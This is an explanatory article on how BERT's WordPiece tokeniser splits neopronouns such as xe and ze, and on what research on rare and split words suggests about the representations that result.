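# Neopronouns in BERT's vocabulary: how xe and ze are tokenised, and what that does to their embeddings

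## Neopronouns, BERT and the claim made in 2021

Neopronouns are third-person pronouns, such as xe and ze, coined as alternatives to he, she and they. BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018 and that developers still use for search and for sorting text. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of text units it works with. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) reported in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* that this vocabulary has entries for "he" and "she" but none for "xe" or "ze". They took the gap as a sign that BERT represents xe and ze badly, and discussed it under the heading of erasure.

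### Neopronouns

People proposed new English pronouns long before the term "neopronoun" appeared in the 2010s. William H. Marshall recorded "ou" in 1789, the composer Charles Crosby Converse introduced "thon" in 1858, and "ze" dates from 1864 at the latest. Merriam-Webster added "thon" to its dictionary in 1934 and removed it in 1961. The Oxford English Dictionary added "ze" in 2018, and "hir" and "zir" in 2019.

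Many people who use neopronouns are non-binary, meaning their gender is not simply male or female. But pronouns do not correspond one to one with genders. Dev and colleagues point out that some non-binary people use he or she, some accept several pronouns, and some use different pronouns at work and among friends.

A pronoun comes with a whole set of forms. Someone who uses xe might leave xyr coat on a chair, and a friend might then pick it up and give it back to xem. The sets that matter most here are these, with he for comparison:

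| Set | Subject | Object | Possessive before a noun | Possessive alone | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | his | himself |
| xe | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |
| ze (with zir) | ze | zir | zir | zirs | zirself |
| ze (with hir) | ze | hir | hir | hirs | hirself |

The spelling of neopronouns varies. Some writers use xir where the table has xyr, and Dev and colleagues use xyr where they introduce the pronouns but xir in their test of BERT. They also pair ze with hir in one place and with zir in another. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* adds xe/xi and ze/zi. A human reader takes xyr and xir for the same word, but a program that matches strings of letters treats them as different, so a result for one spelling may not hold for the other.

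The newest figures on pronoun use come from the Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey of people who do not fit entirely into the category "man" or "woman". It received 43,096 usable responses between 30 July and 30 August 2025. Respondents could choose more than one pronoun set, and 75.0% chose they, 40.6% he and 34.1% she. Xe was the most common neopronoun, chosen by 8.8%, or roughly 3,800 people, while 5.7% chose ze with zir. At least one neopronoun was ticked or typed in by 32.9% of respondents.

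Only 0.46% entered ze with hir in 2025, but that low figure is due more to the form's design than to the pronoun itself. In 2024, when the set was on the tick-box list, 3.2% chose it. The organiser then removed it from the list, so in 2025 people had to type it in. When other sets have moved from the text boxes to the tick boxes, people have chosen them more often, by a median factor of 8.7.

The Gender Census respondents selected themselves. A volunteer runs the survey and promotes it only on social media and by word of mouth; three quarters of respondents were 30 or younger, and 52.8% lived in the United States. The survey also asked a hypothetical question: which pronouns people would be happy with if everyone accepted them and found them easy to learn. The 8.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how many non-binary people go by xe from day to day, and it can't be applied to the general population.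 A 2020 Trevor Project online survey of LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24 found that 4% of respondents used neopronouns, though it asked a different question of a different group. Still, several thousand people told the Gender Census that xe suits them, so how software treats the word is likely to matter to some of them.

### BERT

BERT stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. An encoder takes in a passage of text and returns a vector (a list of numbers) for each unit of the passage. Unlike a chatbot, it does not write replies. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) designed the model so that developers could add one small output layer on top of those vectors and train the whole for a particular job, such as answering questions about a paragraph or telling praise from complaint.

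Before BERT processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. BERT's vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens, which a method named WordPiece selects before training starts. The tokeniser splits any word that isn't in the vocabulary into pieces that are. Researchers call such a word "out of vocabulary", though it usually still reaches the model in pieces. In rare cases, a catch-all "unknown" token replaces it.

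BERT stores a vector, called the input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is 768 numbers long in BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, and 1,024 in BERT-large. The full table of input embeddings in BERT-base has 30,000 × 768, or about 23 million, numbers, a fifth of the model's 110 million. The input embedding of "they" is the same in every sentence. The model adds to it one vector that marks the token's position and another that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to, since BERT can take in text in pairs.

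The sums then pass through 12 layers in BERT-base or 24 in BERT-large. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the passage, both to its left and to its right. The final layer's output is the contextual representation. In "Sam was late because they missed the bus" and "The players were late because they missed the bus", "they" has the same input embedding, but the layers can mix in "Sam" in the first sentence and "players" in the second, so its contextual representations can differ. A complaint that BERT has a bad embedding of some word may therefore be about the input embedding or the contextual representation.

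All these numbers come from training, and the main training task is masked prediction. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and had the model predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. They didn't mask every chosen token because the mask token never appears when people use the model, so a model trained only on masks would be poorly matched to ordinary text. For each chosen position, the model gives a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and training adjusts the model's numbers to make the right entry slightly more probable. The model also trained on a second task, deciding whether one segment really followed another in the source. The training text was a collection of books with 800 million words and the English Wikipedia with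 2,500 million.

Anyone can try masked prediction on the finished model. Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, the download page for one version, gives the example "Hello I'm a … model", for which the model's top predictions are "fashion" (9.0%), "new" (6.3%) and "male" (6.2%). Two more examples on the page show why gender researchers took up the method. The top candidates for "The man worked as a …" are lawyer, waiter and cop, while those for "The woman worked as a …" are nurse (16.9%), waitress and maid. These predictions reveal associations that the model has picked up from its training text. Researchers can also look for such associations by masking a pronoun and seeing which one the model predicts from the rest of the sentence.

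BERT is old by the standards of the field, and models that write text now get most of the public's attention, but encoders are still used in less visible work. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, describe them as essential for tasks other than producing text, because they can score or index large volumes of text cheaply. Their examples include finding documents for a chatbot and filtering training data for larger models. They also still train their own encoders by masked prediction. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) similarly lists search, classification and finding names in text, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends encoders for any task whose output is a label, a stretch of the input or a relevance score.

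The 2018 model is still in circulation. According to Hugging Face, its case-sensitive base version had 3.2 million downloads in a single month in mid-2026, though downloads are a loose measure of use because one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. Other software also uses BERT's way of splitting words. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2 Core ML*, a package that lets iPhones and Macs compare texts by meaning, includes a BERT WordPiece tokeniser. If that way of splitting words does harm xe and ze, it also affects current software, including search and filtering tools, where nobody sees a wrong pronoun on the screen.

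### The claim

Dev and colleagues first surveyed 19 non-binary people with some knowledge of AI, one of whom used xe, about the harm language technology might do. They then examined how BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, represent gendered words. The claim about BERT's vocabulary takes up two sentences in this second part, under the heading "Representational erasure in BERT".

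They state that pronouns like *he* and *she* are in the WordPiece vocabulary that forms BERT's input layer. They write that *xe* and *ze*, though of similar length, are out of vocabulary, and that this indicates "infrequent occurrences of each word and a relatively poor embedding". The similar length rules out the possibility that the neopronouns are too long to have their own entries. They prefer rarity as the explanation, and their count supports it, with over 15 million instances of *he* and about 4,500 of *xe* in the English Wikipedia of March 2021. They don't measure the quality of the embeddings here, but infer that it is poor from the missing entries. The experiment that follows under the same heading is about singular *they*.

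The rest of the argument lies elsewhere in the paper. In a passage on misgendering, which means referring to someone with a gendered word that does not match their gender, they gave BERT sentences containing a possessive such as xir or zir and masked the pronoun that should follow. BERT never ranked xe or ze first, and the researchers attributed the drop in accuracy to the words' out-of-vocabulary status. Put together, the passages make a chain of four steps:

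1. BERT's vocabulary has entries for he and she and none for xe and ze.
2. Xe and ze therefore have poor embeddings.
3. BERT therefore fails to predict them, even in a sentence that has already shown which pronoun the person uses.
4. Non-binary people are therefore subject to erasure, in the paper's sense of having their identities invalidated or obscured.

The paper does not number its argument this way, and it also takes a shorter route, since its heading applies the word "erasure" to the missing entries before any prediction test comes up. But the four steps need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can settle the first by opening the vocabulary file. The second is about vectors. BERT stores no input embedding for a word without an entry, so "a relatively poor embedding" of xe must refer to the pieces or to what the layers compute from them. The third is about behaviour in one particular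 test. The fourth is a judgement about harm to people, which inspecting a model could not settle alone.

The "therefore" in the second and third steps also covers two different ideas. When Dev and colleagues write that the missing entry *indicates* a poor embedding, they treat it as a symptom of how rarely xe and ze occur in the training text. That fits an earlier passage, where they blame the scarcity of text about non-binary people for "meaningless, unstable representations". When they attribute the failed predictions to out-of-vocabulary status, they treat the missing entry as the cause. The two readings call for different repairs. If the splitting does the damage, a developer could add both words to the vocabulary, train their vectors and expect a real improvement. If scarce text does it, there would be little text to train the new vectors on.

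## How BERT's vocabulary is built and what happens to xe and ze

Google released BERT in two versions, each with its own vocabulary. The uncased version lowercases all text and strips accents, while the cased version keeps capitals and accents. In the uncased vocabulary, ze has its own entry, contrary to what Dev and colleagues reported. Xe almost certainly has none, so BERT receives it as two pieces, x and ##e, where ## marks a piece that continues a word.

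Dev and colleagues don't name the version of BERT when they make their claim, and it may hold for the cased one. But in its release notes (DagsHub hosts a copy), Google recommends the uncased version unless the task depends on capital letters, as picking out names does.

### How a word gets an entry

WordPiece builds a vocabulary from single characters upwards. A program counts the words in a large collection of text and splits each one into characters, so that "him" becomes h, ##i and ##m. These characters are the first entries in the vocabulary. The program then scores every pair of neighbouring pieces, joins the highest-scoring pair and adds the result to the vocabulary. Each join changes the counts, so the program rescores the pairs and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose in advance. A common word usually ends up as one piece, but the vocabulary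 may be full before the program has joined the letters of a rare word.

Accounts of WordPiece usually give the score as:

score(a, b) = count(ab) / (count(a) × count(b))

Here count(ab) is the number of times the two pieces appear next to each other, and count(a) and count(b) are the number of times each appears anywhere. A pair scores highly if its pieces appear together more often than you would expect from their separate counts. Google's procedure for BERT may have differed in detail, but this formula is simple enough to work through by hand.

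Suppose a tiny text contains "he" 12 times, "hat" three times, "x" on its own eight times (as in algebra) and "xe" twice. The program starts with five pieces: h, x, ##e, ##a and ##t. A limit of eight entries leaves room for three joins.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ##a + ##t | 3 / (3 × 3) = 0.333 | already joined | already joined |
| h + ##a | 3 / (15 × 3) = 0.067 | no longer occurs | no longer occurs |
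| h + ##at | does not exist yet | 3 / (15 × 3) = 0.067 | already joined |
| h + ##e | 12 / (15 × 14) = 0.057 | 0.057 | 12 / (12 × 14) = 0.071 |
| x + ##e | 2 / (10 × 14) = 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The program creates ##at in the first round, "hat" in the second and "he" in the third. The vocabulary is then full, with "he" as a single entry and "xe" still in two pieces. With a limit of nine entries, the program would have added "xe" too, since x + ##e is the only pair left to join.

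In the example, "hat" gets its entry before "he", although "he" occurs four times as often, because ##a and ##t hardly occur anywhere else. The same effect could favour a neopronoun. Without the eight standalone x's, x + ##e would score 2 / (2 × 14) = 0.071 in the first round, and "xe" would get its entry before "he". Under this formula, a word without an entry may therefore be no rarer than some words that have one. The score also depends on how often the word's letters occur elsewhere, and plenty of text contains an x unrelated to xe.

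Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the related method behind most GPT-style models, leaves out the division. It joins whichever pair is most frequent, so in the tiny text it would create "he" first, with 12 occurrences. It would then create "at" and "hat", reaching its limit with the same eight entries apart from the ## marks. Even without the standalone x's, BPE would still leave "xe" until last. To split a word, BPE repeats the joins in the order it learned them, whereas WordPiece needs only the finished list.

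Both methods depend on the text that the developers supply. TensorFlow's *Subword tokenizers*, a guide to making BERT-style vocabularies, includes one built from Portuguese text. Its entries between positions 1,000 and 1,009 include "malaria" and "palestra" (lecture), alongside ordinary words such as "normalmente". With a different collection of Portuguese sentences, "malaria" might well have been much lower in the list or missing from it.

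### BERT's uncased list

Hugging Face publishes BERT's uncased vocabulary as a list of 30,522 entries, slightly more than the round figure of 30,000 that its designers gave. The list includes 994 empty placeholders, which developers can use for their own words, and a handful of special markers such as [UNK], the unknown token. Single characters from many scripts take up almost 2,000 more entries, because each appears in two forms, one for the start of a word and one, marked with ##, for later in a word. The remaining entries, about 27,600, are words, longer pieces and the most common single-character pieces, such as ##s.

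These 27,600 entries run from common to rare. The first seven are "the", "of", "and", "in", "to", "was" and "he". "She" is 21st and "they" 32nd. Further down, the list contains short alphabetical runs, such as "counterattack, defiant, henan, ze" and "genealogical, nitrate, salamanca, scandals, thyroid". A program that sorts entries by count and puts ties in alphabetical order would produce this pattern. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019) also describes BERT's way of dividing words as purely frequency based. So whatever formula Google used, an entry's position in the list is a fair guide to how often it occurred in the text.

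The vocabulary also reflects the mixture of books and Wikipedia articles in BERT's training text. According to Microsoft's *bert base uncased*, the 11,038 books were unpublished, and the articles came without their lists, tables and headers. Even a word as long as "tortricidae" (11 letters), a family of moths, has its own entry, probably because Wikipedia has so many short articles about moth species. So does "vimes", a surname best known from Terry Pratchett's novels.

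### How BERT splits a word

Once the vocabulary is set, the tokenizer splits each word by fixed rules. PaddlePaddle's version of the tokenizer, *Source code for paddlenlp.transformers.bert.tokenizer*, which also carries Google's and Hugging Face's copyright notices, shows every step.

The program first tidies the text. For the uncased version it converts capitals to lower case and removes accents. It then cuts the text at spaces and makes each punctuation mark a token of its own, so "Xe/xem" becomes "xe", "/" and "xem". Only then does WordPiece deal with the words one at a time:

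1. Look for the whole word in the vocabulary.
2. If it isn't there, drop the last letter and look again, until some opening stretch of the word matches an entry.
3. Keep that stretch as a token and treat the remainder in the same way, with ## in front.
4. If some stretch has no match at all, discard the pieces found so far and replace the whole word with [UNK].

In the code's example, "unaffable" becomes un, ##aff and ##able. "He was a puppeteer" becomes he, was, a, puppet and ##eer. These splits happen to be sensible, but the program uses no rules of grammar. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* gives a Hungarian verb form, "Elvégezhetitek", which BERT's multilingual version splits into El, ##vé, ##ge, ##zhet, ##ite and ##k. A linguist would divide it into El, végez, het and itek.

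The program always takes the longest match at each point and never goes back to try a shorter one. With the tiny vocabulary in the example above, "heat" would become he and ##at, although the word has nothing to do with the pronoun.

The whole word "hex" would become [UNK] in that vocabulary, because the program would find "he" but no ##x. *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter of an online course, gives a similar example in which "bum" becomes [UNK] because a small vocabulary has b and ##u but no ##m. BPE would mark only the missing character as unknown and keep the rest.

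An English neopronoun can't become [UNK] in the uncased version of BERT, because the vocabulary contains all 26 letters, both as the start of a word and as a continuation (marked ##). At worst, xyr is split into x, ##y and ##r. The only exception in the code is that any word of more than 100 characters becomes [UNK].

### What happens to each form

BERT's uncased vocabulary has its own entry for "ze", at about number 27,838. The entry also appears, directly after "henan", in a copy of the vocabulary hosted by the research infrastructure D4Science. That copy is part of a search model built on MPNet, a later Microsoft model that reused BERT's vocabulary and added four entries at the front. Because "ze" is in the vocabulary, the program finds it at the first attempt and keeps it whole, as it does with "he".

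The order of the vocabulary list is evidence that xe has no entry. About 1,800 words and pieces come after ze, down to "necessitated", and they include "xl" and "xander" but not xe. If xe had an entry, it would have to come before ze, among strings at least as common. But xe is clearly rarer than ze in Dev and colleagues' count of the English Wikipedia. The same reasoning applies to ey (object form em), which is rarer still. Xem, xyr, xir, zir and hir are also missing from the part of the list after ze, and it would be surprising if any of them had been more common than ze.

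Em is an exception because it has the same letters as the contraction 'em. The program separates punctuation from letters, so "get 'em" reaches WordPiece as "get", an apostrophe and "em". The contraction is common in novels, so "em" very probably has a vocabulary entry, and "ems" does have one.

A two-letter word that is not in the vocabulary can split in only one way. A three-letter word may split in more than one way, and the result depends on which longer pieces the vocabulary contains. The vocabulary includes ##ir, so xir, zir and hir each take at most two tokens.

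| Form | Own entry in the uncased vocabulary | What BERT receives |
|---|---|---|
| he, him, his, himself | yes | the whole word |
| they, them, their | yes | the whole word |
| ze | yes | ze |
| em | very probably | em |
| xe | almost certainly not | x ##e |
| ey | probably not | e ##y |
| xir | probably not | xi ##r or x ##ir |
| zir | probably not | zi ##r or z ##ir |
| hir | probably not | hi ##r or h ##ir |
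| xem | probably not | x ##em or x ##e ##m |
| xyr | probably not | xy ##r, x ##yr or x ##y ##r |

For xir and hir, the first option is more likely. The program takes the longest opening it can find in the vocabulary, and both "xi" (a Chinese surname and the Roman numeral for 11) and "hi" are common strings in English text. These openings have no more to do with pronouns than the "he" in "heat" does. The split alone doesn't determine how BERT interprets the words, because its layers combine the pieces with each other and with the rest of the sentence.

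Researchers measure this splitting by fertility, the average number of tokens per word. "He was a puppeteer" has four words and five tokens, so its fertility is 1.25. He, him, his and himself have a fertility of 1. Xe, xem and xyr average at least 2 if none of them is in the vocabulary. Ze and zir average 1.5, since ze stays whole and zir takes two tokens. BERT can therefore receive some of a person's pronouns whole and others in pieces, so a test that uses only ze is weak evidence of how the model processes zir.

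The cased vocabulary is a separate list and may not have the same entries. "Ze" at the start of a sentence and "ze" in the middle are different strings in it, so the word's total count is split between them, and each needs to be frequent enough on its own to get an entry. This makes no difference for "he", because both forms are extremely common, but a word near the bottom of the uncased list could easily be left out of the cased one.

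Stripping accents may also have helped ze enter the uncased vocabulary. Dev and colleagues found that most instances of ze in the English Wikipedia are the Polish word for "that", spelled że in Polish. The uncased version removes the dot and counts the word as ze, while the cased version keeps że separate. If Dev and colleagues used the cased version, they may have been right about both words. They do not print the splits, which would have shown which vocabulary they used.

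### How rare xe and ze are

Dev and colleagues' counts come from a March 2021 copy of the English Wikipedia with 4.5 billion tokens. The last column here is that total divided by each count.

| Word | Occurrences | Roughly one in every |
|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | 300 tokens |
| they | 4.9 million | 920 tokens |
| she | 4.8 million | 940 tokens |
| ze | 7,400 | 610,000 tokens |
| xe | 4,500 | 1 million tokens |
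| ey | 2,900 | 1.6 million tokens |

This copy of Wikipedia is at least two years newer than the text on which Google trained BERT, and people may have written about neopronouns more often since then. It is also larger than BERT's share of Wikipedia, which came to 2.5 billion words. At the 2021 rates, that much text would contain about 2,500 instances of xe and 4,100 of ze. The books in BERT's training data would add some more, but Dev and colleagues did not count those. All these figures are counts of letter strings, and most instances of xe and ze in Wikipedia are not pronouns.

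Even so, a few years' difference could hardly close the gap between *he* and either neopronoun, since *he* is more than 3,000 times as common as *xe*.

But whether a word has an entry is a crude measure of its rarity. Ze is in the uncased vocabulary and xe is not, although ze is only 1.6 times as common in their count. Both are about equally rare compared with he, and the cut-off happened to fall between them. If Google had chosen a somewhat larger vocabulary, xe might have had an entry too, but BERT probably wouldn't have known the pronoun much better, because the training text would have contained no more sentences about people who use it.

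### Three meanings of "out of vocabulary"

Dev and colleagues call xe and ze "out of vocabulary". The phrase could mean three things, which differ a good deal in how much of the word is lost.

Some older models, such as GloVe, store one vector per whole word, so a word outside the vocabulary has no vector and the software has to skip it or stop. The GloVe model that Dev and colleagues examined had vectors for xe and ze because both words occurred in its training text, but the vectors reflected other uses of the same letters. Xe has an entry in that model but not in BERT's vocabulary.

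The phrase can also mean that the unknown token, [UNK], replaces the word. Every unknown word then gets the same vector. If xe and ze both became [UNK], BERT could not distinguish them from each other or from a misprint in an unsupported alphabet. Only the surrounding words could suggest that the token stood for a pronoun.

When a word is out of vocabulary, BERT's tokeniser normally splits it into pieces that are in the vocabulary. It splits xe into x and ##e, and the model receives their vectors in that order, so no information about the spelling is lost. The model can distinguish xe from ze, and it can in principle learn that x followed by ##e behaves like a pronoun, just as it can learn that puppet followed by ##eer refers to a person. But it has no single stored vector that training could adjust for xe alone. Training on any other word that uses x or ##e also adjusts the vectors for those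 pieces.

Faulty software can still turn a split word into an unknown one. Apache OpenNLP's *Package opennlp.tools.tokenize*, the documentation for a language-processing library, warns developers not to pass raw text directly to WordPiece. The uncased vocabulary has no capital letters, so every capitalised word becomes [UNK] unless it is lower-cased first. At the start of a sentence, this would happen to both "Xe" and "He". A program that looks up whole words in the vocabulary without splitting them first will find "he" but not "xe", and may use the unknown token's number for "xe" instead.

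The uncased version of BERT has ze in its vocabulary, so none of the three meanings of "out-of-vocabulary" applies to ze there. Dev and colleagues blamed out-of-vocabulary status for BERT's failure to predict ze. If they tested the uncased version, the failure cannot be a result of the tokeniser splitting the word.

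## What a model holds for a word split into pieces

Dev and colleagues infer that a word without a vocabulary entry has a poor embedding. Ze has an entry in the uncased version of BERT, so the inference has to be tested on xe. BERT's layers must build a representation of xe from the vectors for x and ##e and the rest of the sentence, and its quality depends on how well they do so.

### Two shared vectors

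Because x and ##e mostly turn up outside xe, training can't tailor either vector to the pronoun. Vectors of just two numbers are enough to show the effect. Let the first number be high for tokens that behave like pronouns and the second for tokens that behave like algebraic symbols, so that he has the vector (10, 0). (The numbers in real vectors have no such neat labels.) Suppose x occurs ten times in the training text: eight times in algebra, where (0, 10) would be ideal, and twice in xe, where (10, 0) would be. Suppose ##e occurs 40 times, twice in xe and otherwise in words that are neither pronouns nor symbols, where (0, 0) would be ideal. If training settles on the average of what each use calls for, the vectors come out like this:

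| Token | Uses in the training text | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| he | always a pronoun | (10, 0) |
| x | 8 in algebra, 2 in xe | (2, 8) |
| ##e | 38 in other words, 2 in xe | (0.5, 0) |
| average of x and ##e | | (1.25, 4) |

The average of the two pieces leans towards algebra, but BERT does not stop there. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, passes information between positions, so the position that holds ##e can receive a signal that x comes just before it. The second, a feedforward network, then recomputes the vector at each position separately. One unit in that network could work as a detector for xe:

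output = max(0, p + q − 1)

Here p is 1 if the previous token is x, q is 1 if the current token is ##e, and each is otherwise 0. At the plus sign in "x + 2", p is 1 and q is 0, so the output is 0. At the end of another word ending in ##e, p is 0 and q is 1, so the output is again 0. Both are 1 only in xe, where the output is 1. If the unit then adds (9, 0) to the vector at ##e, that vector changes from (0.5, 0) to (9.5, 0), which is nearly the vector of he.

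So two unsuitable input embeddings can still lead to a good contextual representation. But the model must first learn the detector during training, and in this example the training data contains only two instances of xe. The surrounding words can partly make up for this shortage. In "Sam said xe was late", xe appears between "said" and "was", where pronouns often occur regardless of their spelling.

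### BERT and rare words

There is good evidence that BERT often handles split words badly. In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2020) gave uncased BERT short sentences to complete. For "A lime is a …", its top predictions included "lemon" and "fruit". For a kumquat, they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". For a unicycle, which BERT receives as un, ##ic, ##y and ##cle, they were "structure", "unit" and "chain".

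The full test draws on WordNet, a database of how English words are related in meaning. The model must give a word's category ("A lingonberry is a …"), another thing of the same kind ("samosa and …"), its opposite, or the correct spelling of a misspelt word. Every accepted answer is a single token in BERT's vocabulary, so splitting can only affect the word in the question. Schick and Schütze scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. A correct word gets 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/10 in tenth, and the score is the average. They tried several phrasings for each word and counted only the best result, to test the word and not the phrasing.

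They grouped the words by how often each occurs in a Wikipedia collection of just under a billion words. In each cell below, the first number is for BERT-base alone, and the second is for BERT-base with better vectors for its rare words.

| Question | Under 10 occurrences | 10 to 99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.276 → 0.300 | 0.327 → 0.343 | 0.416 → 0.377 |
| Same kind | 0.147 → 0.213 | 0.177 → 0.213 | 0.294 → 0.262 |
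| Opposite | 0.149 → 0.449 | 0.089 → 0.511 | 0.390 → 0.482 |
| Correct spelling | 0.020 → 0.254 | not tested | not tested |

The better vectors come from a method called attentive mimicking. A separate, small model looks at a word's spelling and at sentences that contain it, and learns to reproduce the vectors of words that occur at least 100 times. It combines the two sources as a weighted sum:

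vector = α × (context part) + (1 − α) × (spelling part)

The model sets the weight α for each word. Within the context part, it gives more weight to sentences that resemble each other, on the assumption that they are more likely to show what the word means. Once trained, it can produce a vector for a rare word, which replaces the word's pieces. With such a vector, BERT completed "a salsify is a …" with "shrub", "flower" and "plant" instead of "cocktail" and "toilet".

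The small model learned from less than a third as much text as BERT, yet it improved the scores for rare words on every kind of question. BERT could therefore have learned more from its training text. For frequent words, the new vectors lowered the scores on two of the three kinds of question, which suggests that BERT's own vectors are good for words with enough examples in its training text.

None of this proves that splitting is at fault, because the rare words are mostly the same words that BERT splits. One of Schick and Schütze's side experiments partly separates the effect of rarity from that of splitting. For each split word, they searched for a single vector that would influence the surrounding tokens as the pieces do. BERT's scores barely changed when they replaced the pieces with this vector, so receiving a word as several tokens is not a handicap in itself. But because they fitted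 the vector to imitate the pieces, it would have inherited any faults that splitting had caused during training.

They also tried the plain average of the pieces' input embeddings, which did much worse. BERT's layers evidently extract more information from the pieces than an average can hold, as would be expected if the layers contained something like the detector above.

Xe is hard to place in the table. At the rate Dev and colleagues found, it would appear roughly a thousand times in a billion words, which would put it in the frequent group. But most of those instances are not the pronoun, and the pronoun alone might belong in a less frequent group.

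### Swapping in rare synonyms

Completing a sentence about a lingonberry is an unusual task, and BERT might do well at ordinary tasks without understanding such words. *BERTRAM* (Schick and Schütze, 2019), a follow-up despite its earlier date, tested this with a stronger method for producing the vectors. Attentive mimicking treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while BERTRAM has a copy of BERT process the sentence, with the word's spelling supplied at the start. On the sentence-completion test, BERTRAM raised BERT-base's overall score from 0.112 to 0.269 for the rarest words and from 0.234 to 0.367 for the middle group. Without BERTRAM, BERT-large scored only 0.143 and 0.264, despite having twice as many layers as BERT-base.

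Rare words hardly ever decide the outcome in standard test sets, so the researchers altered three of them, a process they called rarification:

1. They trained BERT to classify the texts, and kept test texts that it classified correctly.
2. In each text, they masked the word whose removal did most to lower the probability of the right answer. If the answer was still right, they masked another, up to five. They discarded the text if the answer never changed.
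3. They replaced the masked words with synonyms or misspellings that occur fewer than 100 times in a collection of Wikipedia articles and books.

"Laundry" became "washables", for example, and a "Japanese actor" became a "nipponese histrion". The test includes only texts that BERT classified correctly with the original words and incorrectly with those words masked. The table gives BERT's accuracy with the rare words, first alone and then with a BERTRAM vector placed next to their pieces.

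| Task | BERT-base | With BERTRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| Topic of a news item (4 topics) | 56.5% | 62.9% |
| Type of thing described (14 types) | 49.3% | 65.7% |

The drop from 100% to about 50% is large, but BERT gets 0% when the words are missing altogether. The rare word restored the right answer in about half the texts, though sometimes by luck, since an odd word can push a classifier toward the right label without conveying its meaning. The test also targets the words that each answer depends on. A pronoun seldom decides the topic of a news item, so a poor representation of xe might not affect the result there.

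### Split and whole words of similar frequency

To find out what splitting does, researchers need to compare split words with whole words that are about as common. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, did so with pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs in which BERT's tokeniser splits neither, one or both of the words. They ran BERT on ten sentences for each word and averaged the word's contextual representations, including those of its pieces if it was split. They then ranked the pairs by how similar the two words' vectors were and compared this ranking with WordNet's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were the same, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

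Their frequency-matched set contains only words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion. Xe, at about 1,000 per billion, would be well inside that range. These are the correlations for BERT:

| Pairs | Neither split | One split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Verbs with one sense | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Nouns with several senses | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
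| Verbs with several senses | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Splitting is associated with a moderately lower correlation in three of the four rows. For BERT, only the differences in the first row are statistically significant. The verb sets are much smaller, with just 387 pairs in the second row, so a real effect there could easily have gone undetected.

Nouns with several senses are an exception, as split ones do no worse than whole ones. In the larger set, which isn't matched for frequency, pairs of split nouns do slightly but significantly better than pairs of whole nouns (0.41 against 0.38). Garí Soler and colleagues considered whether the whole nouns might be unusually ambiguous, but their figures didn't support that explanation.

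Outside that exceptional group, split words do worse than whole words in the early layers but improve faster as later layers add context. You'd expect this if the pieces are ambiguous and the rest of the sentence helps settle what they mean.

It often helps if the split leaves the root of the word intact, unlike the split of "saltshaker" into salts, ##hak and ##er. Among pairs of split nouns with several senses, the correlation is 0.52 when both roots are intact and 0.38 when at least one isn't. The pattern reverses for nouns with one sense, with 0.35 when both roots are intact and 0.40 otherwise. Splitting words into more pieces doesn't necessarily lower the correlation. For pairs of split nouns with one sense, BERT's correlation is 0.49 when the two words total six or more pieces and 0.37 when they total fewer.

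Split words are classified less accurately in a second test, in which the same word appears in two sentences and a classifier decides from BERT's vectors whether it has the same meaning in both. Accuracy is 70% for whole words. For words split in both sentences, it is 57% on a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%. BERT tends to produce similar vectors for any two split words, so the classifier nearly always decides that the meaning is the same. In the full sample, it recognised only 18 of 97 pairs with different meanings. CharacterBERT, a variant that builds each word's vector from its letters and never splits it, scores 66% on the same balanced sample and 67% on words that BERT keeps whole.

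Similarity scores tend to be lowest for pairs of one whole word and one split word, even when their meanings are no further apart than those of other pairs. BERT keeps he whole but splits xe, so a low score between them could partly reflect the split and be weak evidence of how well the model represents xe as a pronoun.

### How later models put words back together

Researchers have since studied how larger models combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word, a process they call detokenisation. Most of this work concerns models that predict the next word using only the text before it. Such a model forms its representation of a word at the last piece, which is the first position with access to the whole spelling. BERT uses text on both sides, so it could do this at any of the word's pieces.

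Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. They took words that the model normally receives whole, such as "cats", and split them into pieces. For 93.2% of these words, the vector of the last piece was, at some layer, closer to the original word's input embedding than to any other. When they introduced typing errors instead, the figure was 66%.

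Words without a vocabulary entry, like xe in BERT, have no such embedding to compare with. For these, the researchers took the vector at the word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word correctly 64% of the time. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with the vector from at least one layer.

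They also found that attention from the last piece to the earlier ones is unusually strong in the first two or three layers and then drops off. The feedforward networks supply the whole word a little later. When the researchers removed the feedforward outputs that matched the whole word, in only about 5% of layers, the share of artificially split test words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random made almost no difference.

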